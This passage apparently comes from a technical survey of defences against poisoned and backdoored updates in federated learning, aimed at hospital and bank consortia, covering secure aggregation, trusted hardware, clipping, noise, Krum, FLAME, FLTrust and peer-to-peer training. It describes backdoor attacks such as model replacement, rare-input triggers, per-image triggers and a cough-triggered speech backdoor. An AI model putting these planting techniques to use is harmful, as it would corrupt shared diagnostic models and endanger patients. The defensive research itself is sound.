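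| Armadillo | Largest entry or length | 3 | The system removes its update |

The last column matters in a small consortium because, if one bad proof stops the round, a dishonest hospital can block training whenever it likes. Ma and colleagues contradict themselves about whether EIFFeL survives such disruption. They list it as doing so in their table but deny it in their discussion of related work. EIFFeL's own definition of security does require it to remove bad updates and continue.

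In simulations with 1,000 participants, Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds to compute a sum, while ACORN-robust took at least 203 to 341 seconds. Armadillo was faster mostly because it spent less time waiting for slow devices. Participants still needed up to 15 seconds of computation for a model of only about 16,000 parameters, and Ma and colleagues say very large models are out of scope.

Armadillo is also a poor fit for hospitals because it relies on a committee of participants to unlock the sum, and with the published settings the committee needs more than 255 members. It also requires the server to follow the protocol. RoFL and ACORN-detect are claimed to protect updates even from a malicious server, but Ma and colleagues argue that nobody has formally proved this for the versions that check updates.

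*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) separates an update's direction from its length. Participants scale the update to a standard length, commit to each entry of the result, and commit separately to the original length. They can also sign their commitments, so an outsider can't submit an update in a hospital's name. One kind of signature can stop a participant from submitting several updates in the same round while keeping that participant anonymous.

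Size limits stop model replacement, which depends on one very large update. They are much weaker against an attacker who spreads the attack over many rounds and uses an unusual trigger. Lycklama and colleagues had one attacker take part in every round of an image task, with 2.5% of the weight. Despite the limit, a backdoor for rare images reached a success rate of 50% after 500 rounds. In a group of ten equally weighted hospitals, each would have four times that attacker's weight. Adding an artificial pattern to ordinary images made them behave like rare ones, so a backdoor triggered by the white square could also work despite the limit.

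Participants could try to prove more than the size of their updates. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) says such proofs can also show that a training step was carried out correctly, but notes that practical systems tend to use proofs of simpler statements because they take less computation. Even a proof of correct training wouldn't stop the technician who adds squares to the image archive, because the proof would still be valid when the training is run correctly on the altered images.

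### Splitting the check between servers

Two servers can check updates with much less work than one, provided they don't share what they receive. Suppose a hospital's update is 40 and the modulus is again 1,000. The hospital sends the random number 733 to one server and 307 to the other. Neither server can learn the update from its own number, but the two numbers add up to 1,040, which wraps around to 40. The servers can then exchange messages that show whether the update is within the limit without revealing it to either of them. Each server adds up the numbers it received from all the hospitals, and combining the two totals gives the sum of the updates.

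Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh introduced this approach in 2017 with Prio, a system for collecting statistics. In 2023, Rathee and colleagues published ELSA, which adapts it to federated learning and limits the length of each update. They reported that ELSA was up to 305 times faster than RoFL and that protecting updates from one malicious server added 7% to 25% to the running time. Updates stay private as long as one of the two servers is honest. As in RoFL, backdoors that are built up slowly and target rare inputs can still pass the length limit.

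Organisations have used Prio on a large scale, though not to train models. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google used it to collect statistics from exposure notification apps. The non-profit Internet Security Research Group and the US National Institutes of Health ran the servers. Companies that train models may find it harder to recruit independent operators. Lycklama and colleagues heard from people in the industry that organisations had struggled to set up such arrangements, even with an outside non-profit.

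A hospital consortium is better placed than a technology company to run independent servers, because its members are already separate organisations. Two university hospitals could run one server each, perhaps with a third party auditing both. They would still have to keep their staff, suppliers and passwords separate, because two servers managed by the same contractor would offer little more protection than one.

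Joint computation can also support more ambitious checks. In *SLVR* (2025), several computing parties calculate the length of each hidden update and reject any that is much longer than the median. They then test each participant's model on other participants' validation data and compare its accuracy with the previous shared model's. This could expose damage that a size limit misses, such as a model that fails on children's scans. A backdoored model would usually pass because the validation data wouldn't contain the trigger.

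### Checking updates inside protected hardware

A server can also check updates inside a trusted execution environment, the kind of shielded hardware used in Google Cloud's design for banks. The processor runs a program in an isolated area of memory and produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program. Each hospital can check the attestation and then encrypt its update so that only that program can decrypt it.

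Inside the protected area, the program can compare the actual updates with one another, run any filter that would work on an ordinary server, and release only the new shared model. This wider choice of filters is a major advantage over RoFL and ELSA, which are practical mainly because their checks are simple. The attestation proves only which program ran, so a backdoor can still pass if that program's filter misses it.

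The extra computing time is usually modest because the processor works on decrypted numbers. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's protected graphics processors, Zhu and colleagues measured an overhead of less than 7% for most typical language-model queries. Comparing ten updates is a different task, but it would probably take far less than the 100 minutes per round estimated for RoFL.

In exchange, hospitals have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the people who reviewed the program, and to trust that nobody can break the isolation. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, an attack that extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which an outside hacker rarely has but the server's operator does. The hardware is supposed to protect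 the updates from that operator. A consortium could reduce the risk by renting the machine from a cloud provider with no stake in the project.

Companies already use protected hardware in federated learning, but not necessarily to look for backdoors. Meta's Papaya system used it to handle the masks for secure aggregation, without inspecting the updates. In Google's newer keyboard system, phones upload encrypted data instead of updates, and a program inside the hardware could also check that data.

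### Could hospitals rely on contracts instead?

A consortium could leave out secure aggregation, let the server read individual updates and forbid the server's operator to reconstruct records from them. The law allows this in principle. The GDPR lets a hospital have another company process personal data on its behalf under a contract that sets out what the company may do, and in the United States HIPAA allows a similar arrangement through a business associate agreement. Hospitals already entrust complete patient records to outside companies in this way, and an update usually reveals far less.

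The safest legal approach is to treat the updates as personal data from the start. A consortium that called them anonymous because a contract forbids reconstruction would have a weak case, since the EDPB's draft guidelines give such bans limited weight. It would still have to secure the updates appropriately, and a regulator could ask why it hadn't used an available technique such as secure aggregation. The need to detect poisoned updates would be a good reason only if the server actually inspects the updates it receives.

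A regulator's view can matter a lot to a federated learning project. In Sweden, two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. According to Valadi and colleagues, the data protection authority, IMY, concluded that the local models might contain sensitive information and that one participant might be able to reconstruct another's data. The project was not extended. Valadi and colleagues add that Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning where organisations assess the risks properly.

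Secure aggregation would not have hidden the two providers' updates from each other, because each could have subtracted its own update from the sum to get the other's. A contract would at least have forbidden them to misuse what they learned. Adding more participants or adding noise to the updates would have helped more, though noise can make a model less accurate.

Some consortia have better reason than others to rely on contracts. Ten hospitals could reasonably do so if they train a modern image classifier, take many training steps between updates and appoint a university hospital to run the server. Reconstructing training images from such updates appears difficult, and the operator has little to gain from trying. The hospitals should still check that they have all received the agreed model, because a contract does not stop an intruder who has taken over the server. They should also limit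 who can open the updates and how long the server keeps them. Deleting updates after every round protects patients best, but it destroys the evidence that would show who planted a backdoor.

Competing banks have more reason to insist on technical protection, because a rival could profit from learning about another bank's customers. Their transaction records are also tables, which are easier to reconstruct from updates than images are. Two independent servers or protected hardware would suit them better than a promise of confidentiality, but they would still have to decide which updates to reject.

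## How a server can filter or limit suspicious updates

A server that can read or check individual updates still needs a rule for handling them. The simplest rule, called clipping, rejects nothing. The server sets a maximum length and shrinks any longer update to it. If $u_i$ is hospital $i$'s update, $\|u_i\|$ its length and $M$ the limit, the server averages these clipped updates:

$$\bar{u}_i = \frac{u_i}{\max\left(1,\ \|u_i\|/M\right)}$$

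An update within the limit stays as it is. A longer one keeps its direction but ends up with length $M$.

In the ten-hospital example, nine honest hospitals propose +0.01 and the attacker proposes +0.40. If the server limits each change to 0.05, it cuts the attacker's to +0.05. The average is then (0.09 + 0.05) / 10 = 0.014, so the parameter ends the round at 0.514 instead of 0.549. Multiplying the update by ten would not help the attacker, because the server would also cut +4.00 to +0.05.

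Clipping works best against backdoors that conflict with what honest hospitals are learning, because small steps can otherwise add up. If honest training doesn't change this parameter, an attacker who moves it by 0.005 per round can cover the full 0.40 in 80 rounds of a 500-round project. But if honest training keeps pulling the parameter back to 0.51, the attacker can't move it past about 0.516.

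### Noise and differential privacy

The server can also add random noise to the average, which blurs the small, precise changes that a backdoor needs. The idea comes from differential privacy, which has a formal definition. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let $A$ be a training procedure that includes some randomness. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible resulting models,

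$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give more privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, one patient's record can make any outcome at most 11% more likely, so the finished model reveals very little about that patient.

The same inequality can limit an attacker if $D$ and $D'$ differ in everything one hospital contributes, which researchers call participant-level privacy. Suppose honest training has a 2% chance of producing a model that misreads a certain marked scan. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a dishonest hospital can raise that chance to at most 3.3%. With $\varepsilon = 3$, the limit is 40%, and with $\varepsilon = 4$ it is above 100%, so it no longer restricts the attacker.

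A guarantee for single records is a much weaker defence. A technician who poisons 300 images changes 300 records, so the exponent grows from $\varepsilon$ to $300\varepsilon$. This may explain why, in *When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026), a standard private training method with $\varepsilon$ between 0.3 and 16 didn't mitigate the backdoor in models trained to detect network intrusions. The method reduced accuracy only slightly.

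Participant-level noise reduces accuracy far more, especially in a small group. A server needs little noise to hide the influence of one phone among thousands. But one hospital in a group of ten contributes a tenth of the average, and noise strong enough to hide that much would also obscure much of what the honest hospitals learned. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that even with 1,000 participants in a round, the limits and noise that stopped their backdoor greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its normal task. With milder settings, the attack still worked if the attacker controlled at least 50 of the 1,000.

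### Whether clipping and a little noise are enough

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues argued in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) that defending against backdoors takes much less noise than protecting privacy. They trained a model to read digits written by 3,383 people, with 30 participants per round. One attacker took part in every round and tried to make the model read certain people's sevens as ones.

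In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. Limiting length to 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on normal accuracy. A limit of 5 was too loose on its own, but adding a little noise partly made up for this. Sun and colleagues warned that an attacker who could count on many rounds might find a better strategy.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) responded a year later in *Attack of the Tails*, which introduced edge-case backdoors. In the earlier experiment, honest participants could hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted sevens, so their training repaired some of the damage. Wang and colleagues avoided this by using rare inputs, such as the Southwest Airlines aeroplanes described earlier. Their attacker also kept each update within the server's limit during training. Although it took part only once every ten rounds, with careful tuning it got past clipping,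 weak noise and every selection rule they tried. When honest participants held half of the rare examples with correct labels, the attack weakened but remained fairly strong.

An attacker who only poisoned data was less successful. In the image task, that attack got past clipping but failed against two rules that select updates by their distance from one another.

Wang and colleagues also proved that backdoors are hard to find in general, even for an inspector who has the finished network and a perfect source of correct labels. Deciding whether the network ever disagrees with those labels is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. They also constructed a backdoor that responds to so few of the possible inputs that a gradient-guided search would almost certainly miss it. Both results concern the worst case, and many real backdoors may be easier to find.

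The two papers' findings are compatible, because clipping stops a crude attack that honest participants' data contradict but fails against a sustained attack on inputs those participants don't have. A dishonest hospital in a group of ten has more influence over the shared model than the attacker in either paper, so it is better placed to succeed.

The approach also worked less well in later tests on text than in those on digits. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated it on Reddit posts, where three backdoors still succeeded about 60% to 70% of the time after clipping. Weak noise lowered two of these rates only to 57% and 55%. Stronger noise, which each participant added before sending its update, lowered all three to between 43% and 55%.

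### Comparing updates with one another

The server can also discount updates that differ sharply from the rest. The median rule takes the middle value of the proposed changes to each parameter. If nine participants propose +0.01 and an attacker proposes +0.40, the median is +0.01, so the attacker has no effect. The trimmed mean drops the few largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Both rules work only if fewer than half of the participants are malicious.

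Krum compares whole updates. With $n$ participants, of whom at most $f$ are malicious, each update $u_i$ gets a score:

$$s_i = \sum_{j \,\in\, N_i} \|u_j - u_i\|^2$$

The set $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to $u_i$. An update with a low score has many near neighbours. Krum uses only the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates, so it discards fewer of the honest hospitals' updates.

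Suppose eight ordinary hospitals propose +0.01, a patient attacker proposes +0.05, and a children's hospital honestly proposes +0.20. With $f = 1$, each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the seven nearest other updates. The ordinary hospitals score 0, the attacker about 0.01 and the children's hospital about 0.24. If Multi-Krum drops one update, it drops the children's hospital's and keeps the attacker's.

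FLAME, by Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, combines selection with clipping and noise:

1. The server measures the angle between every pair of local models. Angles don't change when an attacker multiplies a model.
2. A clustering method looks for a group of similar models that includes more than half of the participants, so at least six of ten hospitals. The server discards all models outside the group.
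3. The server finds the median length of all ten updates, including the discarded ones, and clips the remaining updates to it. Honest updates get shorter as training goes on, and this limit shrinks with them.
4. The server averages the clipped models and adds noise in proportion to the limit.

The clustering step removes only the most conspicuous models. Nguyen and colleagues accept that an attacker can make a poisoned model look normal, and they rely on the noise to counter the poisoned models that remain.

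For all these comparisons, the server needs access to individual updates, or one of the cryptographic or hardware methods that can replace that access. The comparisons also depend on most participants being honest and on honest updates resembling each other.

### Comparing updates with trusted data

A server with some reliable data of its own doesn't have to assume that the majority is right. In FLTrust, by Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, the server collects about 100 clean examples and trains the shared model on them in every round. This gives it an update $g_0$ of its own. It then combines the participants' updates $g_i$ as follows:

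$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_i t_i}\sum_i t_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i \qquad\text{with}\quad t_i = \max(0,\,c_i)$$

The number $c_i$ is the cosine of the angle between $g_i$ and $g_0$. It is 1 if both point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. If three hospitals have cosines of 0.8, 0.2 and −0.1, their weights are 80%, 20% and zero. The server also rescales every update to the length of its own, so an attacker cannot gain influence by multiplying an update by a large number.

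On CIFAR-10, model replacement attacks succeeded 96% of the time against both the median and the trimmed mean, but only 2% of the time against FLTrust. On tissue images from bowel cancer patients, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time even under plain averaging, compared with 3% with FLTrust and 1% with the median.

A subtler attacker may be harder to stop this way. If a hospital trained mostly on genuine scans and added a few hundred doctored ones, its update would point largely in the right direction and get a high score.

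Someone also has to provide the clean examples. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had its own employees type on its phone keyboard for this purpose. Dao and colleagues object that clean data on the server contradict federated learning's promise of privacy, and *FAROS* calls the requirement hard to meet. That seems too pessimistic for a hospital consortium. Radiologists could label 100 scans from a public collection, or each hospital could ask a few patients for consent. If every hospital contributed ten scans, though, a dishonest hospital could poison its ten.

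A more serious problem is which patients the examples represent. If the hospital that runs the server uses its own scans, the server will trust other hospitals more if they resemble that one. Cao and colleagues say their method works as long as the clean examples don't differ too much from the training data as a whole. *Fed-Credit* (2024) reports a test on unevenly distributed digits, with no attacker, in which FLTrust was only 72% accurate, against about 96% for plain averaging. Tusar and Sazid found that when participants differed extremely, a backdoor succeeded 86% of the time against FLTrust. Their method, which also uses trusted data, reduced this to 48%. When the trigger was strong, no defence they tested helped, and the success rate stayed at about 95%.

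### What mathematical guarantees cover

Some defences come with a proof, and a consortium should check which attacks and models the proof covers. Participant-level differential privacy has the broadest guarantee, because it holds for any trigger, but the noise it requires usually makes a small federation's model too inaccurate. CRFL, a method published in 2021, clips the shared model's parameters and adds noise to them. For each input it certifies, CRFL guarantees that the model's answer would have been the same without the attack, provided that the attack stayed below a certain strength. It does not guarantee that the answer is correct.

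FLAME's proof covers only linear models, which are much simpler than the networks that analyze scans. For those networks, Nguyen and colleagues rely on experiments. The proof treats a model with enough differential privacy as free of backdoors, so it also leaves open how small $\varepsilon$ has to be.

Cao and colleagues proved that a model trained with FLTrust stays within a certain distance of the best possible model, no matter how many participants are malicious. The proof requires all participants' data and the server's examples to come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover a federation that mixes children's and general hospitals. It also requires an error function with a single lowest point, which deep networks don't have.

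Better guarantees against backdoors will be difficult to prove. Wang and colleagues showed that certifying a model against backdoors is at least as hard as certifying it against adversarial examples.

### How the rules compare

Papers that propose a defence usually report that it works, so the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, which tests many defences against the same attacks, is more useful. Each round had an average of one attacker among ten participants, as in the hospital example. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 near the end of the attack.

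| Rule | Fixed pattern | Rare images | Computed pattern (A3FL) | Computed for each image (IBA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 46.6% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Clipping | 48.9% | 46.8% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Median | 59.5% | 50.7% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 57.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 32.5% | 31.9% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2% | 35.4% | 60.5% | 100% |
| FLAME | 84.2% | 58.0% | 99.6% | 100% |
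| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 2.8% | 64.5% | 60.8% |

The trimmed mean and FLAME did worse than no defence against the fixed pattern. The reason is fairly clear for FLAME, which rejected mostly honest updates and so gave the remaining attackers more weight. In rounds with attackers, only 4% of the updates it rejected were malicious, and it caught only 11.5% of the malicious ones. Nguyen and colleagues had reported that FLAME removes backdoors with a negligible effect on normal performance.

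The good results in the table also need qualifying. Dao and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the number of malicious updates in each round, which no real server would know. The robust learning rate reverses the change to a parameter when too few participants agree on its direction. It had the lowest attack success rates for rare images and IBA, but in a test without attackers its accuracy was 27.9%, too low for a hospital to use, against 74.8% for plain averaging. In the same test, clipping reached 73.3%, Krum 68.2% and the median 54.1%. Dao and colleagues report these accuracies with their handwriting results.

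No rule is best in every case. On handwriting data, Krum limited the fixed-pattern backdoor to a 0.2% success rate, but backdoors on rare images still succeeded 96.5% of the time. In a one-round attack with multiplied updates on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 0.8% with the trimmed mean and 75.8% with Krum. The multiplied updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum tended to pick one of them.

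### Honest hospitals that look like attackers

False alarms are common even when nobody is attacking. Dao and colleagues found that, in rounds without attackers, the filter FLAME rejected 39.3% of honest updates, DeepSight rejected 25.6%, and BackdoorIndicator rejected 99.1%. In a consortium of ten honest hospitals, a rate of 39% would exclude about four in every round.

These exclusions are unlikely to affect hospitals at random. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest participants correctly labelled photographs of Southwest aeroplanes, while the attacker's were labelled as trucks. Krum never selected an update from the attacker or from the ten honest participants. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted an update from one of the ten, but only when several of them trained in the same round. Weak noise had a similar bias, lowering accuracy on Southwest aeroplanes more than on other images.

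In another of their tests, one honest participant held 588 extra photographs of a different airline's aeroplanes. Krum kept the backdoor out but also rejected this participant's updates, and the finished model was bad at recognising that airline. Without a defence, the model worked better for this participant but contained the backdoor. Both tests used aeroplanes, so they are better evidence of how the harm arises than of how large it would be among patients.

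*A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes work by Touat and colleagues, who found that classical robust rules may filter out honest participants with rare data, which particularly affects minority groups. According to *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025), a wrongly accused participant may suffer damage to its reputation, be excluded from later projects and lose any payment for taking part.

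If a filter regularly excludes the children's hospital, the shared model will be less accurate on children's scans, and the hospital will gain little by joining. The other nine hospitals might not notice, because their test scans show adults. Rare diseases cause the same problem. If only one of the ten hospitals treats a disease, taking the median discards that hospital's contribution on it, because the other nine proposed changes are near zero.

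### Filters from 2026

Recent defences try to reduce false alarms by looking at more than one property of an update. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) first finds the five layers of the network on which the participants' updates disagree most. It groups participants by those layers alone, because a backdoor tends to be concentrated in a few layers. A further check then removes suspicious members from the trusted group and readmits some of the suspects. If a participant is still suspect, the server replaces those five layers of its update with the same layers from the most similar trusted participant, and gives the result less weight.

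Abacha and colleagues report attack success rates below 2.1% and false alarm rates below 10%, while the nearest defence of similar strength had false alarm rates of 31% to 32%. With nine honest hospitals, that would mean fewer than one wrongly flagged per round instead of about three. The replacement step also reduces the harm from a false alarm, though a flagged children's hospital would still lose the layers in which it differs most. Their description of the second check is confusing because they write that honest participants get high scores, but their rules remove high scorers and readmit low scorers.

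Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, propose FedMAST, which takes 28 measurements of each update and compares most of them with the other updates in the round and with earlier accepted ones. Some measurements work in pairs. An attacker who keeps the overall change small may have to concentrate it in the late layers, so the server combines both deviations:

$$\sqrt{z_a^2 + z_b^2}$$

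Here $z_a$ and $z_b$ measure how unusual the update is in each respect. If both are 2.5, the combined score is about 3.5, which exceeds an alarm threshold of 3 even though neither value does alone.

Across six attacks, FedMAST held the average success rate to 1.51%, with an accuracy of 94.84%. Subramanian and colleagues also designed an attack to evade it, which succeeded 1.53% of the time against FedMAST, 32.84% against FLAME and 99.67% against Multi-Krum. This is a better test than most defences get, but the same team designed both the defence and the attack, and their attacker didn't know FedMAST's current thresholds or stored history.

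FedMAST requires the server to identify the same participant from round to round, which is easy with ten known hospitals. Its statistics are less suited to this setting, because ten updates are a small sample for deciding what is normal. In a round that looks suspicious, the server may proceed with as few as three accepted updates.

*FAROS* adjusts the sensitivity of its filter in each round instead of using a fixed threshold. When updates point in very different directions, it loosens the filter to avoid penalizing honest hospitals with unusual patients. An attacker who controls two participants might exploit this by sending an update from one that points far away from the rest, which loosens the filter, and hiding the backdoor in the other's update.

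### The trade-off between privacy, robustness and accuracy

Better engineering can't remove the conflict entirely. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved a lower limit on the error of any method that protects each participant's records from a curious server and also tolerates malicious participants. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error is at least

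$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{d}{(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f}{(\varepsilon m)^2} + f\,G^2\right)$$

Up to $f$ of the $n$ participants are malicious, and each participant has $m$ records. The model has $d$ parameters, $\varepsilon$ is the privacy level, and $G$ measures how much the honest participants' data differ. The three terms in the brackets are the penalty for privacy, the extra penalty for combining privacy with robustness, and the penalty for robustness.

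More data helps with privacy, because the first two terms fall to a quarter if every hospital doubles its number of scans. If the server uses a suitable rule, the middle term is only $f/d$ times the first, so it hardly matters for a model with millions of parameters and one attacker. Allouah and colleagues designed such a rule and showed that the median doesn't make the middle term this small.

The last term doesn't shrink as the hospitals collect more scans. Suppose nine hospitals propose a change of 0 and the tenth proposes 1. If the tenth is honest, the correct average is 0.1. If it is an attacker, the correct average, taken over the honest hospitals, is 0. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any answer it gives is off by at least 0.05 in one of them. It could tell the two cases apart only with information from outside the updates, such as the fact that the tenth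 hospital treats children.

If the hospitals trust the server with their updates, privacy and robustness support each other, according to work cited by Allouah and colleagues. This is consistent with noise helping with both.

The theorem measures robustness by the model's error on honest participants' data. A backdoor triggered only by a white square barely changes that error, so a method could reach the best possible trade-off and still fail to block the backdoor.

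## Training without a central server

Most of the filters described so far run on the server, so participants have to accept someone as its operator, which some organisations won't do. Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues (2021) object in *Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning* that a central custodian of the model's parameters "concentrates power", and that a star-shaped network handles failures poorly. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing*, a technical and legal primer, adds that competitors may refuse to join a federation that puts one organisation in charge. For example, banks training a shared fraud model might distrust whichever bank offered to run the server.

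Participants can instead send their models directly to each other, which researchers call decentralised or peer-to-peer federated learning. This removes the central role that someone could misuse, but it also leaves no one able to compare all the updates.

### The update rule

Each participant has links to some of the others, its neighbours. In every round it trains its model on its own data, sends the result to its neighbours, receives theirs and combines them with its own:

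$$w_i^{t+1} = \alpha\,\tilde{w}_i^{\,t} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{AGG}\bigl(\{\tilde{w}_j^{\,t} : j \in N_i\}\bigr)$$

Here $\tilde{w}_i^{\,t}$ is participant $i$'s model after local training in round $t$, and $N_i$ is the set of the participant's neighbours. AGG is any rule for combining models, such as the average or the median. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the participant relies on its own model. At $\alpha = 1$ it trains alone, and at $\alpha = 0$ it discards its own model and uses the combination of its neighbours' models.

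Without a central server, each hospital ends up with its own version of the model, and a backdoor can be strong in one version and weak in another.

### A backdoor crosses a small network

Suppose four hospitals form a chain, A–B–C–D, and A is malicious. One parameter starts at 0.50 and honest training doesn't change it, but the backdoor requires a value near 0.90. Hospital A ignores what it receives and sends 0.90 in every round. The others use $\alpha = 0.5$ and average their neighbours' values.

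In the first round, B's neighbours send 0.90 and 0.50, which average 0.70. B averages this with its own 0.50 and gets 0.60. C and D have received no manipulated values, so they stay at 0.50.

| After round | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.650 | 0.525 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.681 | 0.550 | 0.513 |

The backdoor travels one link per round and reaches D in the third round through B and C, which are both honest, although D never exchanged anything with A. If a server had averaged all four hospitals equally, the shared parameter would already be at 0.73. The chain therefore slows the attack but doesn't stop it, because nothing counteracts the change to this parameter and all three honest hospitals drift towards 0.90.

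Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, describe the spread with a model borrowed from epidemiology, in which honest training erases a fixed share $\lambda$ of the backdoor in every round. If the attacker injects a backdoor of strength $u$ per round, its strength at a hospital $d$ links away after $t$ rounds is at most

$$u\,(1-\lambda)^{d}\sum_{k=0}^{t-d}(1-\lambda)^{k}$$

The sum has no terms until the backdoor has had time to reach the hospital. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the long-run limit for a hospital three links away is 64% of the limit for a direct neighbour. Real networks don't forget at a constant rate, as Pan and Tang acknowledge, so the formula is more useful for showing the general pattern than for making predictions.

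*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 16 participants, one of them malicious, who each had three neighbours. They trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs with no defence. The attack success rate rose first among the attacker's direct neighbours, where it ended above 80%, and the average over all honest participants reached about 60%. When honest participants rejected three quarters of the malicious updates, the average still reached 34%. In another run, the attacker stopped at round 100. The success rate fell by only 30 percentage points over the next 80 rounds and recovered quickly when the attack resumed.

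### Why filters work less well

Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026) give two reasons in *BackDFL*, a benchmark for attacks and defences in peer-to-peer training. The first is that each participant sees few updates. Hospital B in the chain receives two models. If they disagree, there is no majority, and their median is just their average.

The second is that the attack contaminates a participant's own model, which the participant might use to judge what others send. Suppose B accepts only values within 0.25 of its own. At the start this would block A, whose 0.90 is 0.40 away. If B introduced the rule after round 3, A would be only 0.22 away and would pass. An attacker who knew the limit from the start could send 0.70 first and raise its value as B's rose. A server's filter can drift in the same way, but a server can at least compare each update with all the others from that round.

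### Thirteen defences without a server

The benchmark, published in August 2026, normally uses 20 participants with ten neighbours each. Three participants (15%) are malicious and poison a quarter of their data. Bouchiha and colleagues tested five defences designed for peer networks and eight designed for a central server. Each participant ran the server defences on its neighbours' models. They left out FLTrust because it needs a shared set of trusted examples.

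One test ran the same Neurotoxin attack with and without a server, on a model that sorts smartphone sensor readings into six activities. With a server, Multi-Krum, FLAME and the similarity-based SPP kept the attack success rate to about 16% to 21%. Without one, the rate against SPP rose to nearly 100%. Multi-Krum and FLAME weakened less, but the attack succeeded more often and the backdoor lasted longer, especially in larger networks. The rate also rose to nearly 100% against DeepSight and clipping with weak noise, both already unreliable with a server.

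Some of this gap is probably because Bouchiha and colleagues report the attack's success rate for the worst-affected honest participant. With a server, everyone has the same model, so this rate equals the average, but without one it is the highest rate among 17 different models. That is sensible for a hospital that wants to know how bad its own model could be, but it makes peer networks look worse than an average would.

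The strongest attack in the benchmark was IBA, which computes a separate faint change for each image. The table gives its success rate on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs. "Mixed" means that participants held different shares of the examples with each label.

| Defence | Designed for | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, mixed | Signs, similar data | Signs, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Server | 78.5% | 84.0% | 80.6% | 74.6% |
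| Clipping and weak noise | Server | 80.0% | 87.0% | 84.4% | 80.4% |
| Trimmed mean | Server | 81.0% | 87.0% | 66.7% | 66.4% |
| Multi-Krum | Server | 77.5% | 79.3% | 4.6% | 84.1% |
| FLAME | Server | 87.4% | 88.2% | 10.0% | 67.9% |
| DeepSight | Server | 67.7% | 78.2% | 49.7% | 55.4% |
| SPP | Server | 94.5% | 93.8% | 29.1% | 39.7% |
| MMAD | Server | 69.1% | 76.9% | 8.3% | 83.3% |
| SCCLIP | Peers | 80.9% | 81.0% | 58.8% | 86.6% |
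| BALANCE | Peers | 72.7% | 85.7% | 46.5% | 57.1% |
| ABALANCE | Peers | 90.4% | 91.2% | 8.2% | 37.0% |
| UBAR | Peers | 72.3% | 80.7% | 4.6% | 40.2% |
| DFL-Dual | Peers | 75.7% | 81.7% | 4.4% | 76.5% |

On CIFAR-10, no defence kept the attack's success rate below 67%. Bouchiha and colleagues suspect that models separate the classes in this dataset less clearly, and that the computed trigger exploits this whatever rule the participants use to combine models. Such a trigger works partly as an adversarial example, as Dao and colleagues found in training with a server, and no combining rule could remove that part of its effect.

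The traffic signs are therefore a better test of the defences. When participants had similar data, six defences held IBA's success rate to 10% or less. When their data differed, the rate against Multi-Krum rose from 4.6% to 84.1%, and only SPP, UBAR and ABALANCE kept it below 50%. Hospitals' data differ from one another, so the last column is the most relevant to them. With UBAR, which also tests each neighbour's model on local data, the accuracy of the worst-off participant fell to 83%, while most other defences kept it above 90%.

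ABALANCE is the benchmark team's variant of BALANCE, a rule by which each participant accepts only models close to its own. The variant adapts the limit on how far a model may differ to the models received, and tightens it over time. Averaged over three attacks and both datasets, the attack success rate was 34.7% with ABALANCE and 34.1% with FLAME, both too high for a hospital to accept in a diagnostic model.

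IBA was also much harder to stop than the other attacks. Its success rate exceeded 50% in three quarters of the combinations of defence and data, while A3FL's did so in 35% and Neurotoxin's in 21%. Participants can resist a little by relying more on their own models, but those models become less accurate because they learn less from the other participants' models.

### A cough as a trigger

The triggers in that benchmark are mostly patterns that someone has to compute or paste in. Feng and Stiller (2026), at the University of Zurich, used meaningful ones in *CACTUS*, an attack designed for peer networks. In their speech task, a model recognises short spoken commands and the trigger is a cough. The attack works as follows:

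1. The attacker mixes coughs into recordings of the word "stop". Their label stays "stop", which is correct.
2. During training, each malicious participant measures how the cough changes the model's internal representation of these recordings.
3. It adds the same change to the representations of other words and trains the model to answer "stop".

Someone who inspected the training data would find only correctly labelled recordings, some with coughs. But step 3 requires control of the training software, so a technician who can only edit the archive couldn't carry out this attack.

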